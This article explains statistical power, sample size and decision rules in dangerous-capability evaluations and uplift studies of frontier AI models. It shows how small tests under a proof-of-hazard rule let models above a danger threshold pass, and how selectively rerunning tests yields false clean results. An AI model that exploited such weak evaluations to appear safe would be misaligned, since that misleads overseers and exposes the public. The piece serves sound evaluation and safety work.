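# Small samples and low statistical power in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

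## What does it mean for a test to show that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something seriously harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers of advanced AI run these evaluations on their new models and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards or hold a model back. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published documents that name their thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one.

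Every evaluation is a sample. A developer can ask a model a few hundred questions, or recruit a few dozen volunteers to work with it, and must then infer what the model could do in the wider world. Chance affects any such inference, and the effect grows as the sample shrinks. Statisticians in medicine and toxicology have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the ideas needed here come from them.

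### Thresholds and the tests behind them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one such threshold for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the damage could be catastrophic. For models at this level, Anthropic promises to use software to screen conversations for dangerous content, control who may be exempt from the screening, pay outsiders who find ways around it, and adopt a number of security measures.

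The definition contains no number. "Significantly help" might mean that twice as many novices succeed, or ten times as many, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Someone has to translate the wording into something countable before statistics can help, and a larger sample won't correct a mistake in that translation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes human expert performance as a common yardstick. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key technical tasks, a developer may take this as evidence that an important obstacle remains.

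Developers use four main kinds of test. Question sets, or benchmarks, are the quickest to run. Each question is an item and each attempt at it is a trial, so a model that answers 100 questions five times each produces 500 trials on only 100 items. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work alone. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In expert panels, specialists try to get harmful help from the model, or read its answers and judge how much they would help an attacker.

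An uplift study is an experiment in which researchers divide volunteers, often novices, into groups called arms. One arm has the AI model, the other has only ordinary resources such as the internet, and both attempt the same task. The share who succeed without AI help is the base rate, and the difference between the arms is the uplift. The comparison is needed because an impressive model may still add little. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says evaluations should measure the additional risk a model creates beyond the tools an actor already has. Uplift studies come closest to testing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but adding volunteers to a study is much harder than adding questions to a test. The Frontier Model Forum calls uplift studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run one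 for every model.

### The vocabulary of error

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can break into more than 50% of small practice networks of a certain type. One could build many thousands of such networks, but the developer picks 100 at random and lets the model try each of them once. The model's true success rate is the share it would break into if it could try them all. Nobody knows this rate, and the model's score on the 100 networks is an estimate of it.

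A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model has not crossed the threshold, meaning that its true rate is 50% or lower. The developer commits a type I error (a false positive) if it declares a crossing when there is none, and a type II error (a false negative) if it fails to declare a real one.

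The significance level is the accepted chance of a false positive, often 5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 58 or more of the 100 tasks in nearly 7% of such tests, and 59 or more in a little over 4%. A developer using the 5% level must therefore see at least 59 successes before declaring that the model has crossed the threshold. Statisticians call such a result "significant". They also report a P value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. "Significant at the 5% level" means a P value below 0.05.

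Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. If the model's true rate is 60%, which is ten percentage points over the line, it will reach 59 successes about 62% of the time. The test's power against a crossing of that size is therefore about 62%, and the chance of missing it is about 38%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the test would detect with a stated power, often 80%. Here it is about 13 points over the line, or a true rate of about 63%. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, cites the international guideline for drug trials, under which researchers choose the sample size beforehand to hold false positives to 5% and false negatives to 20%. Hothorn complains that the guidelines for toxicology contain no such clear requirement.

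In an uplift study, the null hypothesis is usually that AI help makes no difference. Rejecting it shows only that the uplift is greater than zero, not that it exceeds the level the developer considers dangerous.

A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value at a stated rate, often 95%. If the model solves 54 of the 100 tasks, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval from 44% to 63%. If it solves 11 of 20, almost the same score, the interval is wider, from 34% to 74%. People often interpret a 95% confidence interval as if it were a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value given a statistical model and the data.

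Developers who make many comparisons at once are more likely to get at least one significant result by chance. Bland's *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, shows that if twenty independent tests are run at the 5% level and no effect exists in any of them, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 64%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, so a developer who tests five separate skills would use a 1% level for each instead of 5%.

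This protection reduces the test's power. In the example, the number of successes required rises from 59 to 63, and a model with a true rate of 60% now reaches it only 31% of the time, half as often as before. Bland warns that the method may miss real differences, especially when the comparisons overlap heavily. Such strictness is useful when a drug company hopes to show that a treatment works, but it seems less suited to a search for danger. Hothorn objects to a similar practice in toxicology, where the guidelines recommend strict control of false alarms across all doses, which makes missed hazards more likely.

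### Three places a result can fall

The interval around a result can lie wholly below the threshold, wholly above it, or on both sides of it. (A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so it is slightly stricter than the one-way test above, and it takes 60 successes rather than 59 for the whole interval to lie above 50%.) The last two columns of the table give the verdict under two decision rules.

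| Tasks solved out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | Position | Proof-of-hazard rule | Proof-of-safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 26% to 45% | wholly below 50% | below threshold | below threshold |
| 54 | 44% to 63% | straddles 50% | below threshold | above threshold |
| 65 | 55% to 74% | wholly above 50% | above threshold | above threshold |

When the interval includes the threshold, the data are compatible with the model being above or below it, and further analysis of the same data won't settle which. The developer still has to decide how to treat the model, so it needs a decision rule. A proof-of-hazard rule treats the model as below the threshold unless the test shows that it is above, while a proof-of-safety rule treats it as above unless the test shows that it is below. The two rules give opposite verdicts for any result from 41 to 59 successes. For example, the model in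 the middle row scored above the threshold, but a proof-of-hazard rule would still treat it as below.

In a very small test, the rule determines the verdict regardless of how the model performs. With only three tasks, the interval is 44% to 100% if the model solves every one and 0% to 56% if it solves none. Both intervals include the threshold, so a developer following the proof-of-hazard rule would treat even a perfect scorer as below it, while one following the proof-of-safety rule would treat even a model that failed every task as above it.

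A developer could ignore the interval and check only whether the score exceeds 50%. This is simpler, but Hothorn objects to the practice in toxicology because it doesn't account for measurement uncertainty.

The names of the two rules also come from toxicology, where Hothorn finds that researchers almost always use proof of hazard, although their aim is to be confident in negative results. Some regulators use the other rule. When simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk, the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* requires field studies to assume that a pesticide does harm unless the data show otherwise. The method is an equivalence test, which can support the statement "no effect larger than X". According to *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, which deals with genetically modified crops, an advantage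 of this approach is that it makes those who want to demonstrate safety responsible for running well-replicated experiments with enough power.

Real decisions are seldom as mechanical as either rule. A difference between two crop varieties may be harmless, and *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, also on modified crops, advises against ever letting statistics decide food safety automatically. AI developers likewise combine several tests with judgement, but they still have to favour one conclusion when the evidence is inconclusive. In August 2026 OpenAI chose caution. It tightened security around its model Astra because it could not rule out the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, after further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the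 model met that threshold.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A proof-of-hazard rule can do harm because a test that fails to show danger does not thereby show safety. The classic warning against confusing the two is Altman and Bland's one-page note in the *British Medical Journal*, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They observed that doctors habitually called a clinical trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between two treatments, as though it had shown that the treatments were equally good. Usually the trial had shown only a lack of evidence for a difference.

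Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and the injection procedure sclerotherapy. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With 100 patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered clinically worthwhile. That is no higher than the usual chance of a significant result when there is no difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

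Other trials had the same problem. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials without significant results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in how well the treatments worked. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of drugs, chiefly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. The long run of inconclusive results had delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

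In those cases the neglected effect was a benefit. Altman and Bland also discuss harms, such as pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of cattle disease to people, and ask whether a lack of clear evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing. They advise looking beyond the P value to the estimated size of the effect and its confidence interval, which is likely to be wide for small risks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cautions that when an AI model is tested with simulated attacks, a negative result may mean only that statistical noise has hidden a capability that a larger sample would reveal.

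Hothorn writes that in toxicology, under a proof-of-hazard rule, a smaller sample makes a claim of safety more likely. The analogous claim to be examined for AI is that, under such a rule, weak tests favour developers by making them more likely to avoid stronger safeguards or a delayed release, and that this effect is greatest when the model's true ability is only slightly above the threshold. This could be true even if no developer had ever chosen a weak test on purpose, because the claim concerns how the rule and the sample size work together.

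## How does a small sample let a model above the threshold pass?

The developer in the earlier example considers a model dangerous if it can break into more than 50% of a certain type of practice network. Suppose the model's true rate is 60%, which is above the threshold, but the developer doesn't know this. The developer follows a proof-of-hazard rule and uses a one-sided 5% test, which checks only for evidence that the rate is above 50%. A model "passes" if the developer treats it as below the threshold after the test.

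### Twenty networks

The developer must first work out how many successes on 20 networks would count as strong evidence. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% behaves like a fair coin tossed 20 times. It has a 5.8% chance of 14 or more successes, which is slightly too high for a 5% test, and a 2.1% chance of 15 or more. The developer therefore needs at least 15 successes.

For the real model, the chance of exactly k successes is the number of ways to choose k networks from 20, multiplied by 0.6 to the power k and by 0.4 to the power 20 − k. This gives 7.5% for 15 successes, 3.5% for 16, 1.2% for 17 and about 0.4% for 18 or more. These add up to 12.6%, so the test has a power of about 13% and the model passes about 87% of the time.

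With only 20 trials, a developer has to observe at least 15 successes, or 75%, before it can declare that the true rate is above 50%. The model's most likely score is 12, which matches its true rate of 60% but is three short. A model with a true rate of 70% would reach 15 successes only 42% of the time. The true rate has to be 80% before the test has an 80% chance of detecting that the model is above the threshold.

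More trials bring the required score closer to the threshold:

| Independent trials | Successes required | Score required | Power if the true rate is 60% | Power if the true rate is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 13% | 6% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% | 34% | 13% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% | 62% | 24% |
| 158 | 90 | 57% | 80% | 34% |
| 618 | 330 | 53% | over 99% | 80% |

The sample sizes in the last two rows come from *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001), which lists them for small cancer trials. These trials test whether enough patients respond to a new drug to justify a larger study, and the same arithmetic applies to testing a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a model ten points above the threshold, the developer needs about 160 trials. For a model five points above it, the developer needs about 620.

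These counts assume that the trials are independent. Repeated attempts at the same item carry less information than attempts at new ones, so a developer who counts them as new items will overestimate the test's power.

Power rises unevenly as trials are added, and sometimes falls. Going from 20 networks to 21 raises the power against the 60% model from 13% to 20%, because the developer still requires 15 successes. With 22 networks the developer requires 16, and the power drops to 16%. According to the manual for the statistics software SAS, this happens because successes come in whole numbers, so the real false-alarm rate stays somewhat below 5% and changes with each added trial. When that rate falls, power can drop by more than the extra trial raises it. In the 20-network test the real rate is 2.1%. Accepting 14 successes would raise it to 5.8% and double the power to 25%.

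This makes standard approximations unreliable for small tests. In A'Hern's example, a common formula gives a sample size of 34 patients for a trial meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. By exact calculation, a trial of that size has a 3% false-alarm rate and 84% power.

### Why the required sample grows with the inverse square of the distance

The pattern in the table follows from how a score varies by chance. If a model with true rate *p* makes *n* independent attempts, the standard deviation of its score, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Because *n* is under a square root, the developer needs four times as many attempts to halve the standard error.

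Let *p*₀ be the threshold. In a one-sided 5% test, the score required lies about 1.645 standard errors above *p*₀. For the model to reach it 80% of the time, its true rate must in turn lie about 0.84 standard errors above the required score. The distance between the true rate and the threshold must cover both gaps:

*p* − *p*₀ = 1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Solving for *n* puts the squared distance in the denominator:

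*n* ≈ (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Krishnamoorthy and Peng derive this approximation in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* and recommend it as a starting point for an exact search. When both rates are near 50%, each square root in the numerator is close to 0.5, and the formula reduces to about 1.55 divided by the squared distance between them. This gives 69 trials at a distance of 15 percentage points, 155 at 10 points and 618 at 5 points. A'Hern's exact tables give 69, 158 and 618. For a model one point above the threshold, the developer would need about 15,500 trials.

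With thresholds close to 0% or 100%, the numerator changes too, but the distance still has the larger effect. *KinyaMed* (2026) gives an example from planning a medical test set, which must show that a model catches more than 91% of critical cases, with 80% power and a stricter 2.5% error rate on each side. The test needs 145 cases if the model's true rate is 97%, 365 if it is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%. Because power zigzags as the sample grows, the plan also requires it to stay at 80% or more for the nine sample sizes after the chosen minimum.

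Tests can easily have far fewer trials than they need. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, includes a test for a preference that people show 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. According to an appendix, about fifty trials would give 80% power, but the first version of the benchmark has six. With six trials, only a perfect score would be statistically significant in a one-sided 5% test, and an agent that showed the preference as often as people do would get one about 10% of the time.

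A small test is enough for a model far from the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 95% on the practice networks would almost certainly succeed in at least 15 of 20 attempts. But developers run these tests because they suspect that a model may be close to the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed a threshold. As developers release better models, some will be too close to the threshold for a small test to show which side they are on, unless progress comes in jumps large enough to skip that range.

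According to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal measurement standards, wrong decisions about manufactured goods are most likely when measured values are close to the limit, and a factory that rarely produces such items has fewer chances to go wrong. For a similar reason, *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify releasing a system, counts dangerous-capability evaluations as conservative evidence only where the developer shows a large margin of safety.

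### What happens if the developer has to prove safety

Under a proof-of-safety rule with the same 20 networks, the developer can clear the model only if it succeeds on 5 or fewer, because a model at exactly 50% would score that low 2.1% of the time. The 60% model scores that low about 0.2% of the time, so the developer almost never clears it.

The test instead misclassifies harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 40% is below the threshold, but it will get 6 or more successes in about 87% of tests, and each time the developer must treat it as dangerous.

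| True rate of the model | Correct verdict | Chance of a wrong verdict under proof of hazard | Chance of a wrong verdict under proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | below threshold | 0.2% | 87% |
| 60% | above threshold | 87% | 0.2% |

Both columns come from the same 20 trials, so reversing the rule adds no information and only moves the error from one kind of model to the other. OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Under proof of hazard, an imprecise test leaves the public exposed to a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards. Under proof of safety, the developer pays for safeguards or delays that the model didn't require, and its customers may lose some of the model's benefits.

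When a rule requires strong evidence of a violation, a less precise measurement lets more violators pass, as speed cameras show. OIML describes a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If the police want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket, they can fine only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more. By the same formula, a cheaper radar with an uncertainty of 5% would raise that to about 118 km/h. OIML considers such a rule suitable when someone wants clear evidence of a violation before taking action against a person, and there is a good argument for it when the alternative is to punish the innocent. Whether to give a developer's model the same benefit of the doubt is a matter of policy.

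Comparing the score directly with the limit, which OIML calls simple acceptance or shared risk, is a compromise. If the developer declares a crossing whenever the model breaks into 11 or more of the 20 networks, it will miss a model with a true success rate of 60% about 24% of the time and raise a false alarm over one with a true success rate of 40% about 13% of the time. Both error rates are still high, and OIML puts the chance of a wrong decision at up to 50% when the result is very close to the limit.

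The two rules also differ in which error the researcher can control. Perry, ter Braak and colleagues (2009) point out in *Statistical aspects of environmental risk assessment of GM plants* that scientists can easily fix the rate of false positives in advance, but not the rate of false negatives, which depends on the unknown truth and on the quality of the experiment. Clearing a dangerous model is a false negative under proof of hazard but a false positive under proof of safety, so under proof of safety the developer can hold the rate of this error to 5% however small the test is.

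A developer with a harmless model then has a reason to run a bigger test. Using 158 trials instead of 20 raises its chance of clearing the 40% model from 13% to 80%. Under proof of hazard, more trials would barely raise that chance, because the model already passes the small test 99.8% of the time. *How many to sample?* explains that animal welfare monitors can set up the same reversed test. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this approach to AI and conclude that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support their claims that a capability was absent.

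In most fields, low power hurts the party trying to prove something. *Lessons for assessing power and feasibility from studies of health care delivery*, from the poverty research centre J-PAL, warns that the organisation running a social programme often bears the risk of an underpowered study, since a programme that works may appear not to. A developer under a proof-of-hazard rule is in the opposite position, because it would prefer the study to find no effect.

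### Comparing people with and without AI help

An uplift study has two samples, one per arm, and chance affects both. Suppose each volunteer's work is scored, and the scores in each arm have standard deviation σ. With *n* people per arm, the average of one arm has variance σ²/*n*. The two averages are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between them has variance 2σ²/*n* and standard error σ × √(2/*n*).

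Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, shows how to turn this into a statement about what a study can find. In a one-sided 5% test, the observed difference must be at least 1.65 standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance of getting there, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The minimum detectable effect is the sum of the two:

minimum detectable effect = 2.49 × σ × √(2/*n*)

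The last column of the table translates each effect into a comparison between people, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | Share of the control arm that the average AI-assisted volunteer must outscore |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 87% |
| 25 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 75 | 0.41 | 66% |

With ten people per arm, a study is likely to detect the effect of AI help only if the help lifts an average novice above about seven-eighths of the unaided group. The required effect is about 1.15 standard deviations, slightly larger than if σ were known, because σ must be estimated from the study's own small sample. The inverse-square rule applies here too, so a developer must recruit four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.

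Bloom finds that splitting volunteers 70 to 30 instead of equally raises the minimum detectable effect by only 9%. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test matters more. Most evaluators by convention use a two-sided test, which can also detect harm to performance. At the 5% level, this raises the multiple from 2.49 to about 2.80, so with 25 people per arm the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Bloom argues that a study meant to inform a decision should use a one-sided test if only an increase would change that decision. That seems right for uplift studies, because a developer wouldn't need stronger safeguards if its model made novices worse at building weapons.

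All these figures are for a test of whether there is *any* uplift. If the developer regards half a standard deviation as dangerous and must show that the uplift exceeds that level, the minimum detectable effect is added to that level. With 25 people per arm, the true uplift would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations, more than twice the dangerous level, for the study to have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift exceeds it.

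Researchers disagree about how strict the significance test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, to keep unreliable findings out of the literature. In a study with 50 people per arm, moving a one-sided test from the 5% level to the 0.5% level would cut the power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation from 80% to about 47%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) keeps the 5% level for studies of harmful uplift, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It also calls for at least 95% power against the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. If that effect is half a standard deviation, a one-sided test needs about 87 people per arm. A strict level makes sense for a claim that AI improves teaching, but in a test for danger it protects against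 false alarms, which are the less serious mistake.

### Rare successes

Many uplift studies record only whether each volunteer completed the task. The standard deviation is then √(*b*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, the share of people who succeed unaided. It is 49 percentage points when *b* is 40%, and 22 points when *b* is 5%. Since results vary less when success is rare, one might expect uplift to be easier to find when the base rate is low.

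A low base rate *b* makes a fixed gap in percentage points slightly easier to detect, but AI help may well multiply people's chances of success instead. Doubling a 5% chance adds only 5 points, while doubling a 20% chance adds 20. When *b* is small, the gap between the arms shrinks in proportion to *b*, but the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to the square root of *b*. A study therefore needs roughly twice as many people to detect the same multiple at half the base rate.

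The next table shows this for one-sided 5% tests. Its figures allow for the extra variation in the AI arm when more people succeed there.

| Base rate | Success rate with AI that a study with 75 people per arm would detect with 80% power | The same as a multiple of the base rate | Power to detect a doubling with 75 people per arm | People per arm for 80% power to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
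| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | over 99% | 18 |
| 20% | 38% | 1.9 | 85% | 64 |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 53% | 157 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 31% | 342 |

At a base rate of 5%, about four of the 75 people in the control arm will succeed. If AI doubles the rate, about eight will succeed in the AI arm, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of four. The study's power is even lower than the table shows, because the table uses an approximation that overestimates power when counts are this low. Researchers often use Fisher's exact test in such cases. With four successes in the control arm, that test requires eleven in the AI arm for a significant result, and its power to detect the doubling is about 23%.

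In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that these low completion rates limited the statistical power of its analyses.

Researchers must also guess the base rate before they start, and they tend to guess too high. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024) compared plans with results in 321 large heart trials. In 61% of them, the researchers had overestimated how many control patients would have the event the trial counted, such as a heart attack. A developer could make the same mistake. If it expected a base rate of 10%, it might recruit 157 people per arm to detect a doubling with 80% power. If the base rate turned out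 to be 5%, its power to detect a doubling would fall to about 51%.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer compares two versions of a model on harmful prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and a new version that halves that rate. To detect the improvement with 80% power, the developer would need about 3,679 prompts per version. The eight test suites Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts, and their power to detect this improvement ranges from 15% to 59%. If the original rate were 8%, half of the suites would have enough prompts to detect a halving with 80% power. Kaur assumed these harm rates, so the figures describe what each suite could detect at those rates, not how good it is.

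One remedy is to record more than success or failure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, recommends measuring quantities such as enzyme activity or the time a task takes, instead of having observers label a yield as high. A finer scale can show differences between two volunteers who both fail but get very different distances through the task. Even so, the paper concludes that most studies of real uplift risk will probably be too small to have meaningful statistical power, so researchers will have to weigh the numbers together with what they observe in the laboratory.

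## When does a clean result show that a capability is absent?

Developers often want to claim that a model can't do something dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this an inability argument. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, developers make it implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains how to make this argument about hacking. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker and picks the easiest, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attacks and shows that the model scores below a set level on them.

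A clean result, in which the model fails every attempt, is stronger evidence that a capability is absent when the model had more attempts and the testers tried harder to make it succeed.

### The rule of three

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 10% success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 failures don't rule that rate out. A model with a 20% rate would do so only about 1% of the time. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

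(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which gives the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate not ruled out | 3/*n* |
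|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 such operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

A possible success rate of 14% is high for a dangerous capability. At that rate, an attacker who can retry, and can tell when an attempt has worked, would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 78% of the time.

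Some statisticians consider the rule too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that a deliberately cautious bound can cause problems in later calculations, and that it is better to start from everything already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several risks compounds the pessimism. Suppose an attack has two steps and the model has failed each of them 20 times. Multiplying the upper bounds on the two success rates gives 1.9%. If every success rate was equally plausible before the tests, the chance that the true product exceeds 1.9% is under 1%, rather than 5%. But prior knowledge can also count against a model. If its weaker predecessor sometimes managed the task, 20 failures by the new model look more like bad luck or a faulty test than a missing capability.

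### Testing for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the claim of absence into a one-sided test. The developer names a threshold rate *p*₀ in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the model's true rate is *p*₀ or higher. The developer may declare the capability absent only if a model with a true rate of *p*₀ would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding so few times. This applies the earlier proof-of-safety rule to rare successes.

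The result doesn't have to be perfectly clean. For a threshold of 5%, the developer has several options:

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

All three plans have at most a 5% chance of clearing a model at the threshold, but the shortest one doesn't clear nearly half of the models that are well below it. With only 20 trials, the developer can't clear any model, because even if the model fails every trial, success rates of up to 14% can't be ruled out. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of absence had too little power, judging each one against the threshold implied by the policy claims that went with it.

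A test can't show that a capability is absent without a threshold for what would count as having it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for concluding that its o3 model could not yet give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, without explaining what results would have changed that conclusion. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported.

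A developer who tests several capabilities has more chances to clear one by mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two remedies, the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes correction. With five capabilities and a 5% threshold for each, Bonferroni raises the number of clean trials required from 59 to 90 per capability. The extra strictness protects the public by guarding against clearing a dangerous model. It is unnecessary if the developer will withhold safeguards only when all five tests come out clean, because a model with even one of the capabilities would then have at most a 5% chance of passing all five.

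### Stopping early without cheating

Rerunning a 59-trial test after the model succeeds, and reporting only the new set, makes a clean result more likely even when the model has the capability. A model exactly at the 5% threshold has a 4.8% chance of a clean first set, but a 9.5% chance of at least one clean set in two and a 39% chance in ten. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), a robotics paper, warns that even adding trials to an inconclusive result and testing again invalidates the statistical guarantee of an ordinary test.

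Sequential tests let a developer check the evidence after every trial. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *Quantum sequential parameter testing* (2026) illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads either always or 90% of the time. A single tail rules out the first possibility, so the test can stop.

For an AI model, the developer might compare a dangerous success rate of 5% with a safe rate of 1%. The safe model fails 99% of the time and the dangerous one 95%, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of safety by about 1.04. A success is five times likelier from the dangerous model, so it divides those odds by five. The developer clears the model once the evidence favours safety by 20 to 1, and flags it as dangerous if the evidence favours danger by 5 to 1. With these limits, the chance of clearing a model that succeeds 5% of the time is at most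 one in 20, and the chance of flagging a model that succeeds 1% of the time is at most one in five.

The developer clears the model after 73 failures in a row, and each success adds 39 to the number of failures required. A model that succeeds 1% of the time takes about 100 trials on average, compared with 124 for the fixed test with similar error rates. A model that never succeeds takes 73 trials, 41% fewer than the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. The savings matter most for long agent tasks, where each trial is expensive.

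### How far should a clean result change one's mind?

Kaur, who studies harmful answers to test prompts, measures a clean result by how far it should shift belief. Suppose a model answers harmfully either 1% of the time or, if it is safer, 0.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, or (0.99/0.995)ⁿ for *n* independent prompts. To push this ratio down to some target τ, the developer needs

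*n* ≥ ln τ / ln(0.99/0.995)

Halving the odds that the model is the more harmful kind (τ = 0.5) takes 138 prompts, and cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458. Kaur also gives the number of prompts needed to keep the chance of "false certification" below 5%, using the same calculation as the rule of three. False certification occurs when a model with the higher harm rate produces no harmful answers.

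| Clean result needed to… | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result could not even halve the odds for harm rates below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any kind of weapons-related harm is that rare, because nobody has good measurements, but advises developers who suspect it to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

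Kaur uses the same arithmetic against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet all three standards at a 1% harm rate. A clean result on it would cut the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. Kaur points out that such a result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer, but both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so a single one favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of about seven. One harmful answer in 520 is evidence of danger only when the higher rate being tested is below about 0.27%.

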